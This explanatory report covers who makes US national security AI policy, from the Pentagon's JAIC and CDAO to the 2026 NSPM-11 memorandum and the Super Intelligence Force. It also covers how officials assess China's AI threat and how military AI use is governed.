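# US national security policy on AI: who makes it, which threats officials stress, and how military use is overseen

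## What was the Pentagon's AI policy office?

Several institutions together make US national security policy on artificial intelligence (AI). The President issues orders and memoranda to the executive branch. Congress passes a defence act every year. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, writes the rules for the armed forces. (Since September 2025 the department has used the secondary name Department of War.) The Pentagon's first AI strategy, from 2018, defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) repeated this definition in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review for Congress of the department's plans. The definition is broad enough to cover both software that forecasts when a helicopter part will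 fail and software that helps to pick targets.

"The Pentagon's AI policy office" may refer to either of two bodies. One was the strategy and policy staff inside the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the department's first central AI office. Mark Beall was the first head of that staff, and Greg Allen led it later. The other was the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Michael Horowitz ran from 2022. The two reported to different officials and did different work, so it matters which one a "former Pentagon AI policy chief" led.

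### How the Pentagon makes policy

The Secretary of Defense has a large civilian staff, whose under secretaries and other senior officials write policy in fields such as research, procurement and intelligence. The armed services recruit, train and equip forces, and buy most of the equipment. The combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command, use those forces in operations. An AI office on the Secretary's staff can therefore write rules and offer shared tools, but the services hold most of the money and the commands run the operations.

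The Department of War's current rulebook, *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), allows a senior official to set policy only within the field that a charter or similar document assigns them. The main kinds of document differ in who signs them and how easy they are to undo.

| Document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Binds the President and the Pentagon until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down |
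| Presidential memorandum | The President | Binds executive agencies within the limits of statute; a later President can revoke it |
| Directive | The Secretary or deputy secretary | Sets policy and assigns duties across the department; due for update or cancellation within ten years |
| Instruction | A senior official on the Secretary's staff | Sets policy within that official's own field |
| Directive-type memo | The Secretary, the deputy or a senior official | Covers urgent matters; normally lapses after two years |
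| Secretary's policy memo | The Secretary or deputy secretary | Sets policy at once, outside the usual review |
| Strategy | Usually the Secretary, the deputy or the responsible office | States goals; needs orders, rules and budgets to take effect |

Most of the decisions in this section began as memos, in large part because memos are faster. Under the timetable in the Department of War rulebook, a new directive needs about 160 working days of review after the responsible office finishes its draft, or 192 with an optional extra legal check. A memo from the Secretary or the deputy skips this review.

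### From the JAIC to the CDAO

The idea of a central AI office came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of advisers from business, universities and non-profits. In October 2016 the board urged the Pentagon to set up a centralised, well-resourced organisation for applied AI research, according to the research centre GovAI in *JAIC*. On 27 June 2018 Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which he put under the chief information officer, the official in charge of the department's networks and computing. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) reported that the centre would oversee almost all AI work in the services and defence agencies, except projects under $15 million, which stayed with whoever ran them.

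The centre's first director was Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who shared a surname with the deputy secretary. Shanahan (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, told a Senate subcommittee that the JAIC would coordinate AI projects above $15 million a year but would not control how the services carried them out or paid for them. It could press those projects to use common tools, sound testing methods and shared standards. It also led some projects of its own, and the early ones included maintenance forecasts for H-60 helicopters, disaster relief, the defence of military networks, and the analysis of surveillance data, which included the older Project Maven. The JAIC's *A Timeline of Transformation* puts its staff at about 30 at the end of 2018 and more than 200 about two years after the founding.

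Congress then raised the JAIC's rank through the annual defence bill for fiscal 2021, which moved it from the chief information officer to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official. The bill also let the JAIC's director spend up to $75 million on developing, buying and sustaining AI, as reported in C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). Until then the JAIC had no buying authority. Some later histories omit this step. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) attributes the move up from the chief information officer to the reorganisation of December 2021, but Breaking Defense (2021) was already describing the JAIC that month as reporting directly to the deputy secretary.

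That reorganisation dealt with a different problem. The JAIC, the Defense Digital Service (a team of technologists for urgent software problems) and the Chief Data Officer had been working separately on overlapping tasks. On 8 December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) to bring them together. The office, also called the CDAO, took over a data analytics platform called Advana from the comptroller's staff as well. It started work on 1 February 2022 under an acting head, and the JAIC ceased to exist as a separate body that June.

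Hicks wanted the Chief Data Officer to work for the CDAO, but the defence act for fiscal 2020 required that official to report through the chief information officer, and a memo could not override that law. In the memo that opened the new office, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), she could only "operationally align" the data officer with the CDAO, leave the legal reporting line unchanged, and ask the CDAO to draft a bill for Congress that would change it.

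A companion memo, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), split AI work among the Secretary's senior staff, so from the start no single office held all of AI policy. The research and engineering chief, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, kept policy for basic research and early prototypes. The CDAO took over from operational prototypes onwards and led policy on "Responsible AI", the department's term for its ethics and safety rules. The chief information officer kept cloud computing, networks and cybersecurity. The under secretary for policy, whose staff handles strategy and relations with other governments, would advise the Secretary on how AI changes the security environment.

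Hicks had also asked for a draft of a permanent charter by 1 June 2022. The charter did not take effect until 18 November 2024, so the CDAO ran on memos for almost three years. The Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), as the charter is titled, let the CDAO issue binding instructions across the department and use the Secretary's own powers within its field, unless a law or executive order reserved them. It has the CDAO reporting directly to the Secretary. Hicks's memos had the CDAO reporting to the Secretary through her as deputy, and in practice the deputy was the immediate boss.

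In 2022, GAO found that the department lacked guidance that clearly defined who was responsible for what when the services and other organisations worked together on AI. The charter did not fill this gap. Officials promised a second directive that would, but they had not published it by August 2025 and were still working on it a year later.

### Why the reporting line matters

The deputy secretary runs the department from day to day and can settle disputes between an under secretary and a service. An office that reports directly to the deputy can raise its disputes there without first having to persuade a lower-level boss who has other priorities. Hicks later said she wanted an "empowered" CDAO, according to the Congressional Research Service.

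The same analysts compare the CDAO with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. The unit once reported to the research and engineering chief, and senior officials reportedly felt that this had "impeded its influence". Congress then passed a law requiring the unit's director to report directly to the Secretary. The CDAO's position had weaker legal protection, and in August 2025 a new deputy secretary moved the office under the research and engineering chief by memo. Jack Shanahan, by then retired, thought the message to the force was plainly "This isn't a priority." Supporters of the move expected closer ties between research and fielding.

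Most of this evidence is the opinion of people who have run such offices or worked alongside them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might ask GAO to study how reporting structures affect the department's ability to field AI safely and quickly. Such a study would be a better basis for judgement. Rank is also not the only factor, since the JAIC's early weakness came as much from having no control over the services' budgets as from its place under the chief information officer.

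### Beall, Allen and Horowitz

Mark Beall's post was inside the JAIC. Two biographies from his time there give slightly different titles. ACT-IAC's *Mark Beall* calls him Chief of Strategy and Policy, while BootstrapLabs' *Mark Beall* calls him Chief of Strategic Engagement and Policy. Both list nearly the same duties, which were to lead the centre's technical policy, its strategy and communications, and its dealings with other agencies and foreign governments. Later biographies inflate the title a little. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Mark Beall* calls him the centre's "inaugural Director of AI Strategy and Policy". The Federation of American Scientists' *Mark Beall, Jr* shortens this to "inaugural Pentagon AI Policy Director", which a reader could easily mistake for a department-wide post.

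The exact dates of Beall's tenure are less certain than his title. The JAIC existed from June 2018 to June 2022, and Beall came before Allen, so he served in the earlier part of that period. His job was to help the new organisation spread AI through the military. While he was in the post, ExecutiveGov reported his argument that the Pentagon had to learn from industry how to use AI and how to use it responsibly. He has since become president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and his warnings about losing control of advanced AI came after he left government.

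The strategy and policy function continued after the JAIC ended. When the CDAO filled its senior posts in June 2022, one deputy took charge of policy, strategy and governance. Allen went to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Colin Kahl, then under secretary for policy, launched the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office within his organization in late 2021, and Horowitz became its first director in April 2022. In an interview with Allen, published as CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz said the office covered directed energy, biotechnology and hypersonic weapons as well as AI and autonomy. He said the CDAO was in charge of getting AI into use across the department, while his office dealt with what the military wanted AI for, whether that matched the defence strategy, and how it fitted with the rest of the government.

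In July 2023 the department merged the office with the Force Development office, which handled the policy staff's part in the budget process. Horowitz led the combined office as a deputy assistant secretary. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the merger was meant to give emerging technology more weight in planning the future force (*In major reorg, Pentagon forms new Force Development and Emerging Capabilities Office*). Horowitz similarly told Allen that the people thinking about AI policy would now also argue over budgets. He returned to the University of Pennsylvania in 2024. A spokesperson could not immediately say whether the Pentagon had chosen a successor (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon's autonomous weapons policymaker departs for academia*).

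Horowitz's first office was several steps below the Secretary, since he reported to an assistant secretary who reported to Kahl. He and his team still played a major part in the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's closely watched policy on autonomy in weapons.

### The rules they left behind

The oldest of the general rules are the five ethical principles that Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted in a memo of 21 February 2020:

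- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for how the department develops and uses AI.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** staff understand the technology well enough, with data sources and methods that others can audit.
- **Reliable:** each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness for those uses throughout its life.
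- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it.

The principles describe the result the department wants but give little detail on how to achieve it. In May 2021, Hicks tried to supply that detail in a memo with six Responsible AI tenets. They cover governance, meaning oversight structures and clear accountability; the trust of the troops who use a system, which rests on training, testing and monitoring; risk controls from design through purchase to use; checks that a requirement for AI reflects a real operational need and its risks; cooperation with industry, universities and allies; and a workforce with the right skills. The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway followed in June 2022. It turned each tenet into goals and tasks and made a named office responsible for each task.

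All of these rested on the Secretary's authority, so a later Secretary could replace them without asking Congress. The 2024 charter strengthened them by making the CDAO responsible for applying the 2020 principles and developing methods to test AI systems.

President Biden's memorandum of 24 October 2024, known as NSM-25, covered the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. In it, he told agencies to adopt advanced AI faster while managing the risks. He also made the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, the government's main contact with private developers for voluntary safety testing. He asked the institute to seek tests of at least two frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, before their public release.

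A framework that the White House issued alongside the memorandum set the detailed limits. It banned agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from the steps critical to a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. It allowed a longer list of "high-impact" uses but required minimum safeguards for them, including a risk assessment, realistic testing, trained operators, human oversight and continued monitoring.

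An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of these safeguards for a particular system. The officer first had to assess the system and find in writing that following the safeguard would increase the overall risk to privacy, civil liberties or safety, seriously obstruct critical operations, or do grave damage to national security. The clause about critical operations left plenty of room for judgement. At the Pentagon, waiver decisions fell to the CDAO, who under the Department of Defense charter of November 2024 was both the chief AI officer and the principal official for accelerating the adoption of AI.

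NSM-25 was still in force when Biden left office in January 2025. Because it was a presidential memorandum, his successor could rescind it, and President Trump did so in June 2026.

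## Who sets national security AI policy now?

As of December 2026, two officials hold much of the day-to-day authority over national security AI. Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, supervises most of the Pentagon's central technology offices, including the CDAO. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October to coordinate AI policy across the government. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Both officials work under NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump used to replace NSM-25 on 5 June 2026.

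### The CDAO under the research and engineering chief

Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg put the CDAO under Michael in a memo of 14 August 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, his stated aims were to put a single official over AI strategy, development and use, and to link research more closely with deployment. He also wanted clear long-term responsibility and funding for the department's main AI platforms, and simpler management that left the CDAO's legal duties intact. In its announcement, the CDAO (2025) tied the move to the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration told the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

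The Congressional Research Service calls the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan saw it as a sign of low priority, and other analysts expected new bureaucratic obstacles. A defence official told the trade publication MeriTalk that the change would not add layers of review.

Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting principal deputy, gave the fullest reply, in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). He said that the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering tools, and that the move had made AI "more prominent". But Mapes works under Michael, and he offered no figures on delivery times before and after the move. The office launched GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial chatbots, within four months of the move, but that does not show that the old arrangement would have been slower.

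The CDAO's influence also depends on that of its new boss, Michael, whose authority Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expanded in January 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*, Hegseth made Michael the department's single chief technology officer and replaced three overlapping councils with one group under his leadership. Hegseth also gave the CDAO the lead on seven priority AI projects. Any part of the department that refuses a CDAO request for data now has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can resolve the matter or take it to the deputy secretary. The CDAO now has less direct access to the deputy secretary than before, but more power in disputes over data. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the rationale for the January changes but still expected friction, because they blurred the lines between Michael's own office and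 the units beneath it.

Michael's control has legal limits. By law, the Defense Innovation Unit still reports to the Secretary, and the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons, reports to the deputy secretary. Hegseth acknowledged in his memo that only Congress could change this. In October 2026 a source told Vincent that the unit's new head, Travis Metz, would report directly to Hegseth, as would his predecessor, Owen West, who left to work on a planned Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*).

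In November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reported that the office's programmes and contracts would continue as before. Cameron Stanley, who once led Project Maven and later worked at Amazon Web Services, has run the office since January, when Douglas Matty left for the Golden Dome missile defence programme.

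The public can now see less of how the office works. Before the change, the CDAO website listed Kaleb Redden as deputy for policy, the nearest equivalent to the jobs Beall and Allen held in the JAIC. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that by late November the site listed only Stanley and Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence, and an anonymous source suggested that several senior posts were empty. It is therefore unclear from the outside who, if anyone, leads AI policy below Stanley.

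### What NSPM-11 requires

NSPM-11 covers the Pentagon, the intelligence community and any other agency that uses national security systems or has a national security role. Its text, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), sets out policy under four "pillars".

Under *adoption*, agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff frontier models "without delay". *Adaptation* means starting from commercial or open-source technology and drawing on a range of suppliers. Agencies may customise systems or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. *Assurance* covers testing and security, and requires that no company be able to disable or materially alter a system troops depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly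 violate the policy. *Accountability* forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain answerable for keeping to these limits.

The assurance pillar requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to do so in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended range. Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues a given set of objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results, and to "take corrective action as needed".

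A system can be controllable without being steerable if operators can watch it closely and stop it when it goes wrong, but can't make it pursue the right objective. The definitions set no minimum score or test for either property. The controllability definition is also less specific than the Pentagon's 2020 principle that AI should be "governable", which expressly includes switching a system off. "Corrective action" could include a shutdown, but the memorandum leaves that to later guidance.

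Most of the detail was to come from documents and programmes due within 90 days (by 3 September 2026) or 120 days (by 3 October 2026).

| Due | Who is responsible | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Secretary of Defense | Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons |
| 90 days | Committee on National Security Systems; White House budget director | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements |
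| 90 days | No official named | Issue a classified annex |
| 90 days | President's science and technology adviser; budget director | Plan access to computing power, including high-security facilities and an AI test range |
| 120 days | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence; heads of agencies with intelligence units | Change procurement so that new models from several vendors arrive quickly |
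| 120 days | Secretaries of Defense and Energy; Director of National Intelligence; director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Form partnerships with willing companies to protect frontier models; start joint exchanges of data and models |
| 120 days | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts |
| 120 days | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence | Develop and begin an AI training curriculum |
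| 120 days | Secretary of Defense; Director of National Intelligence; NSA director | Write a joint risk strategy with baseline security practices; submit standard testing methods |

The agencies do not appear to have published any of the resulting documents by early December 2026, though they may still have met the deadlines. The annex is classified, White House officials review the risk strategy and testing methods before publication, and a change in procurement practice may never produce a public document. Without these documents, outsiders cannot yet judge how much of the assurance pillar exists in practice.

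### How it differs from NSM-25

Both memoranda order agencies to adopt advanced AI quickly while keeping human officials responsible for its use. They differ mainly in their rules for particular uses. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which included the framework of banned and high-impact uses, and the public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent list. It does not repeat the framework's bans on taking humans out of nuclear launch decisions or tracking people for exercising their constitutional rights. NSPM-11 does prohibit unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, but this adds little because agencies already had to obey the law.

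Waivers also serve different purposes in the two memoranda. Those in NSM-25 lifted safeguards for particular systems. Under NSPM-11, a waiver lets an agency head keep working for up to a year with a company whose contract should otherwise end, and the agency head must report this to two White House advisers.

Testing has also moved away from the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. Trump told the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to write the test methods. The Commerce Secretary is not among the 15 officials to whom he addressed the memorandum. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz, Council on Foreign Relations), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the change as bringing testing in-house. The new arrangement only partly replaces the old one, because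 NSPM-11 deals with systems the government itself intends to use and, unlike NSM-25, does not ask for models to be tested before companies release them to the public.

Nguyen also notes that the Biden administration pressed for shared international norms. NSPM-11 sets a narrower international task, directing the Secretary of State to work with allies on threats from foreign AI and share intelligence findings where appropriate.

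Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office under Biden, nevertheless sees "more continuity than change" in the new memorandum. He welcomes its emphasis on a human chain of command and thinks the update to Directive 3000.09 makes sense. But he questions whether this White House will respect its own written limits, and he wants Congress to monitor whether it does.

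The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, is much more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 promises to respect rights but gives agencies almost no instructions for doing so. It also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy and civil liberties, since constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is more positive about the wording and counts the bans on censorship, bias and unauthorised surveillance among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US policy document on AI. But it, too, finds no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement to enforce them.

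The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that NSM-25 slowed adoption with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single vendors, but it gives no example of a system that NSM-25 delayed. It also lists, among the President's achievements, agreements that the Pentagon announced in May 2026 with eight AI companies for use on classified networks. NSM-25 was still in force that month, so it did not prevent the department from signing several vendors. The fact sheet calls civil liberties "non-negotiable" and relies on the chain of command to protect them.

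EPIC's criticism is accurate for the text as published. The governance policy due in September could address part of it. Trump asked its drafters to follow the budget office's rules for civilian agencies as closely as appropriate, and those rules include minimum safeguards for high-impact AI. Until that policy is published, though, there is no public replacement for the safeguards that agencies lost with NSM-25.

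### The intelligence agencies and White House advisers

NSPM-11 assigns its Pentagon duties to the Secretary, who can delegate them, and in several cases to the NSA director. It gives no task by name to the CDAO or to Michael. The Director of National Intelligence shares many of the Pentagon's duties but depends heavily on cooperation from officials such as Hegseth, because most intelligence agencies belong to other departments.

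The director must also make foreign AI a priority for intelligence collection and analysis, a task the Pentagon does not share. This covers other countries' chips, models, applications and AI policies where these threaten US security or competitiveness. Clayton inherited the task, since Trump signed the memorandum almost six weeks before Clayton's Senate confirmation hearing, which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) dates to 15 July.

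The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so it is well placed to connect the two. Its AI Security Center, created in 2023, works to protect AI systems from theft and attack. NSPM-11 makes the centre the channel for partnerships with AI companies. These may include sharing intelligence on threats, attacking models in joint exercises to find weaknesses, helping to vet staff and improving the security of data centres. One stated aim is to stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Only "willing" companies take part, so the centre cannot use this provision to impose security standards on a developer.

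White House advisers shape much of this work. Michael Kratsios, the President's science and technology adviser, leads the computing plan jointly with the budget director. He and the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity, both review the risk strategy and the testing methods before publication. In November Trump named Kirsten Davies National Cyber Director, according to JNS's *Pentagon’s Kirsten Davies to lead White House cyber office*. Davies had been the Pentagon's chief information officer, in charge of its networks, so the department must replace her.

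### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments. MeriTalk reported that Clayton leads it with Michael, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told the group to coordinate federal work on AI and deal with companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

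Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said, "We still do not know what authority this new role will have." He asked whether the role would include developing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models.

Later reports answer him only in part. The White House had not released details about the group when Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* described its charter from other media accounts. According to those accounts, Clayton is chair, the other three leaders are vice chairs, and Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members. The Force has 120 days, until February 2027, to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force reportedly adopted the charter and asked the President's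 science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Of the coverage cited here, only *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports those decisions.

Clayton has described the job in stronger terms. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that companies are responsible when their products hack websites, and that the Force is working on how they should report such incidents. It is considering whether to make reporting mandatory. So far, its known duties are to coordinate, consult and recommend. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that when the Force's members met six companies on 3 December, the meeting produced dates for carrying out the voluntary Accord. Representative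 Lori Trahan, another Democrat, made the related criticism that Congress has not authorised the initiative. Without that authorisation, a later President could easily close it on his or her own, just as Trump opened it.

The Force's leaders do have powers through their regular posts. Ferguson's commission can take companies to court over deceptive or unfair practices, and Michael controls the office that brings AI into the Pentagon. Michael's two roles may conflict, since he is responsible for speeding up military adoption of AI while helping to lead a review of its risks. The Justice Department has set up a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that this task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group.

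### What "super intelligence" means in government documents

In an executive order of 29 September 2026, which Hindustan Times printed in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The term therefore includes software that forecasts when a helicopter part will fail, whereas researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems well beyond human ability.

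Trump justified the new name by saying that current systems far exceed what scientists had in mind when they coined "artificial intelligence". Hindustan Times interpreted it as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI. The order did not change existing laws, regulations or contracts, according to a legal analysis in Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. Kratsios had until 28 November to send Trump a proposed statutory definition. If Congress passed one that differed from the current definition of AI, the reach of existing AI laws could change. For now, "SI" in a Pentagon document can be read as AI of any kind, so officials need another term for systems that exceed human ability.

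### The main offices in December 2026

| Body | Head | Powers over AI | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | President Trump, with advisers including Michael Kratsios | Issues and revokes memoranda; reviews risk strategy and test methods | Advisers report to the President |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | Coordinates agencies and recommends policy; no publicly known power to bind companies | Trump and Susie Wiles |
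| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Jay Clayton | Coordinates intelligence agencies; sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI | President |
| Department of Defense | Pete Hegseth; Steve Feinberg is deputy | Sets binding policy for the armed forces | President |
| Research and engineering office | Emil Michael | Sets technical direction; supervises the CDAO; handles disputes over data | Hegseth and Feinberg |
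| CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office | Cameron Stanley | Leads the seven priority AI projects; issues department-wide instructions under its 2024 charter | Michael |
| AI Security Center | Part of the NSA | Works with willing companies to protect frontier models | NSA director |

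## What do officials say about the threat from China and other states?

The AI threat US officials stress most in public is that China will use the technology to gain an economic or military lead. Officials argue that China may overtake the United States in AI, and that rivals field military AI with fewer restraints. They also accuse China of stealing or copying American models, and of acquiring American chips and research by legal and illegal means. The public evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others, and the government's decisions on chip sales have not always been consistent with these claims.

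### The 2025 and 2026 threat assessments

The main public source is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report that the law requires the intelligence community to produce. It gives the agencies' joint view and focuses on the year ahead.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) arranged most threats by country, so it covered AI mainly as one of several technologies that China and Russia were pursuing. Press coverage such as Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* led with China's armed forces and hackers, then turned to AI.

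A year later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gave AI its own section. It called AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and named China as the most capable competitor. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, repeated both judgements to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March, stressing that she was giving the intelligence agencies' assessment and not her own opinion (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026).

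| Subject | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| China's aim | Displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030 | Displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030 |
| Military use | China pursues "intelligent weapons" and probably plans to use language models for deception, fake news and false personas | Armies have used AI for targeting and faster decisions in recent conflicts; no Chinese example |
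| Theft | China has stolen hundreds of gigabytes of intellectual property from companies on three continents | No mention of model theft or distillation |
| Chips | China can make 7-nanometre chips but struggles with quality and volume | China is working to depend less on the United States for chips and AI |
| Russia | Uses AI for deepfakes and anti-drone equipment | No named use of AI |

The 2026 report therefore puts more emphasis on AI in general but gives less detail about how any rival uses it. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) also reports that the agencies left out AI disinformation. In 2025 they had described pro-China accounts using AI-generated news anchors to stir up arguments over abortion and immigration. The agencies gave no reason for the omission, but the new layout may explain part of it, since the 2026 report covers threats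 by type before region.

The 2026 assessment was also milder towards China in places. The agencies wrote that Beijing wanted a stable economic relationship with Washington, and that talk of "adversary alignment" exaggerated how closely China, Russia, Iran and North Korea work together. Hawkish analysts disliked this. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the agencies underestimated America's adversaries, above all in cyberspace and over Taiwan.

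Russia is a much weaker competitor in AI. According to the 2025 assessment, its few chipmakers had mastered production only down to 65 nanometres and hoped to mass-produce more advanced 28-nanometre chips by 2030. Russia's use of AI in Ukraine worried the agencies more, because the experience could improve Russian tactics in a later conflict with the United States or its allies. The 2026 report describes Iran and North Korea as cyber threats without attributing any particular AI capability to either, though Gabbard expected AI to make hackers everywhere faster.

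### Is China about to take the lead?

China's government published a plan in 2017 to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The agencies' 2026 report describes the United States as the leader in AI innovation and chip design. It also lists China's advantages, which include a large pool of talent, extensive data, government money and a growing set of foreign partnerships. The agencies published no measure of the gap between the two countries and no forecast of when China might close it.

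Outside measurements show Chinese models close behind American ones. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by less than 3% on a public ranking in March. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that replaced the AI Safety Institute, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro model that spring and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The two results are compatible because a ranking based on people's preferences in short conversations can show a near tie between models that differ a lot on long, hard tasks. Neither result covers models that American companies have built but not released.

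Chips are China's weaker point, though it is making progress. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) cites forecasts by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, will take nearly 80% of China's AI server market this year, while the foreign share will fall from 34% to 21%. American export controls and Beijing's own limits on foreign purchases both push buyers in China towards Chinese chips, so the figures do not show that these chips are as good as Nvidia's.

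A country could have the best AI model and still be slow to use it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that the advantage will go to whichever military adopts AI fastest, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo rests on much the same view. China's official targets also emphasize adoption. The government wants AI in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). If adoption matters most, an eight-month gap between models is less important than it looks, and the agencies' point about China "driving AI adoption at scale" deserves more attention than the 2030 date.

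### Does China accept fewer limits on military AI?

President Trump wrote in the opening section of the White House memorandum NSPM-11 that competitors had developed AI and autonomous technology for military and intelligence use "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The public text names no country and gives no example.

The civil liberties claim is easy to support in China's case. In 2025 the agencies described Chinese firms as world leaders in mass surveillance technology, and the state is their obvious customer. The claim about human oversight of weapons is harder to check. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of public requests for proposals that the Chinese military issued in 2023 and 2024. They found demand for AI for a wide range of tasks, including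 supporting commanders' decisions, tracking ships and satellites, operating uncrewed vehicles, and conducting information operations. The requests are good evidence of the military's intent but give little evidence about its restraint, because they describe what the buyer hopes to get and seldom set out who must approve a strike.

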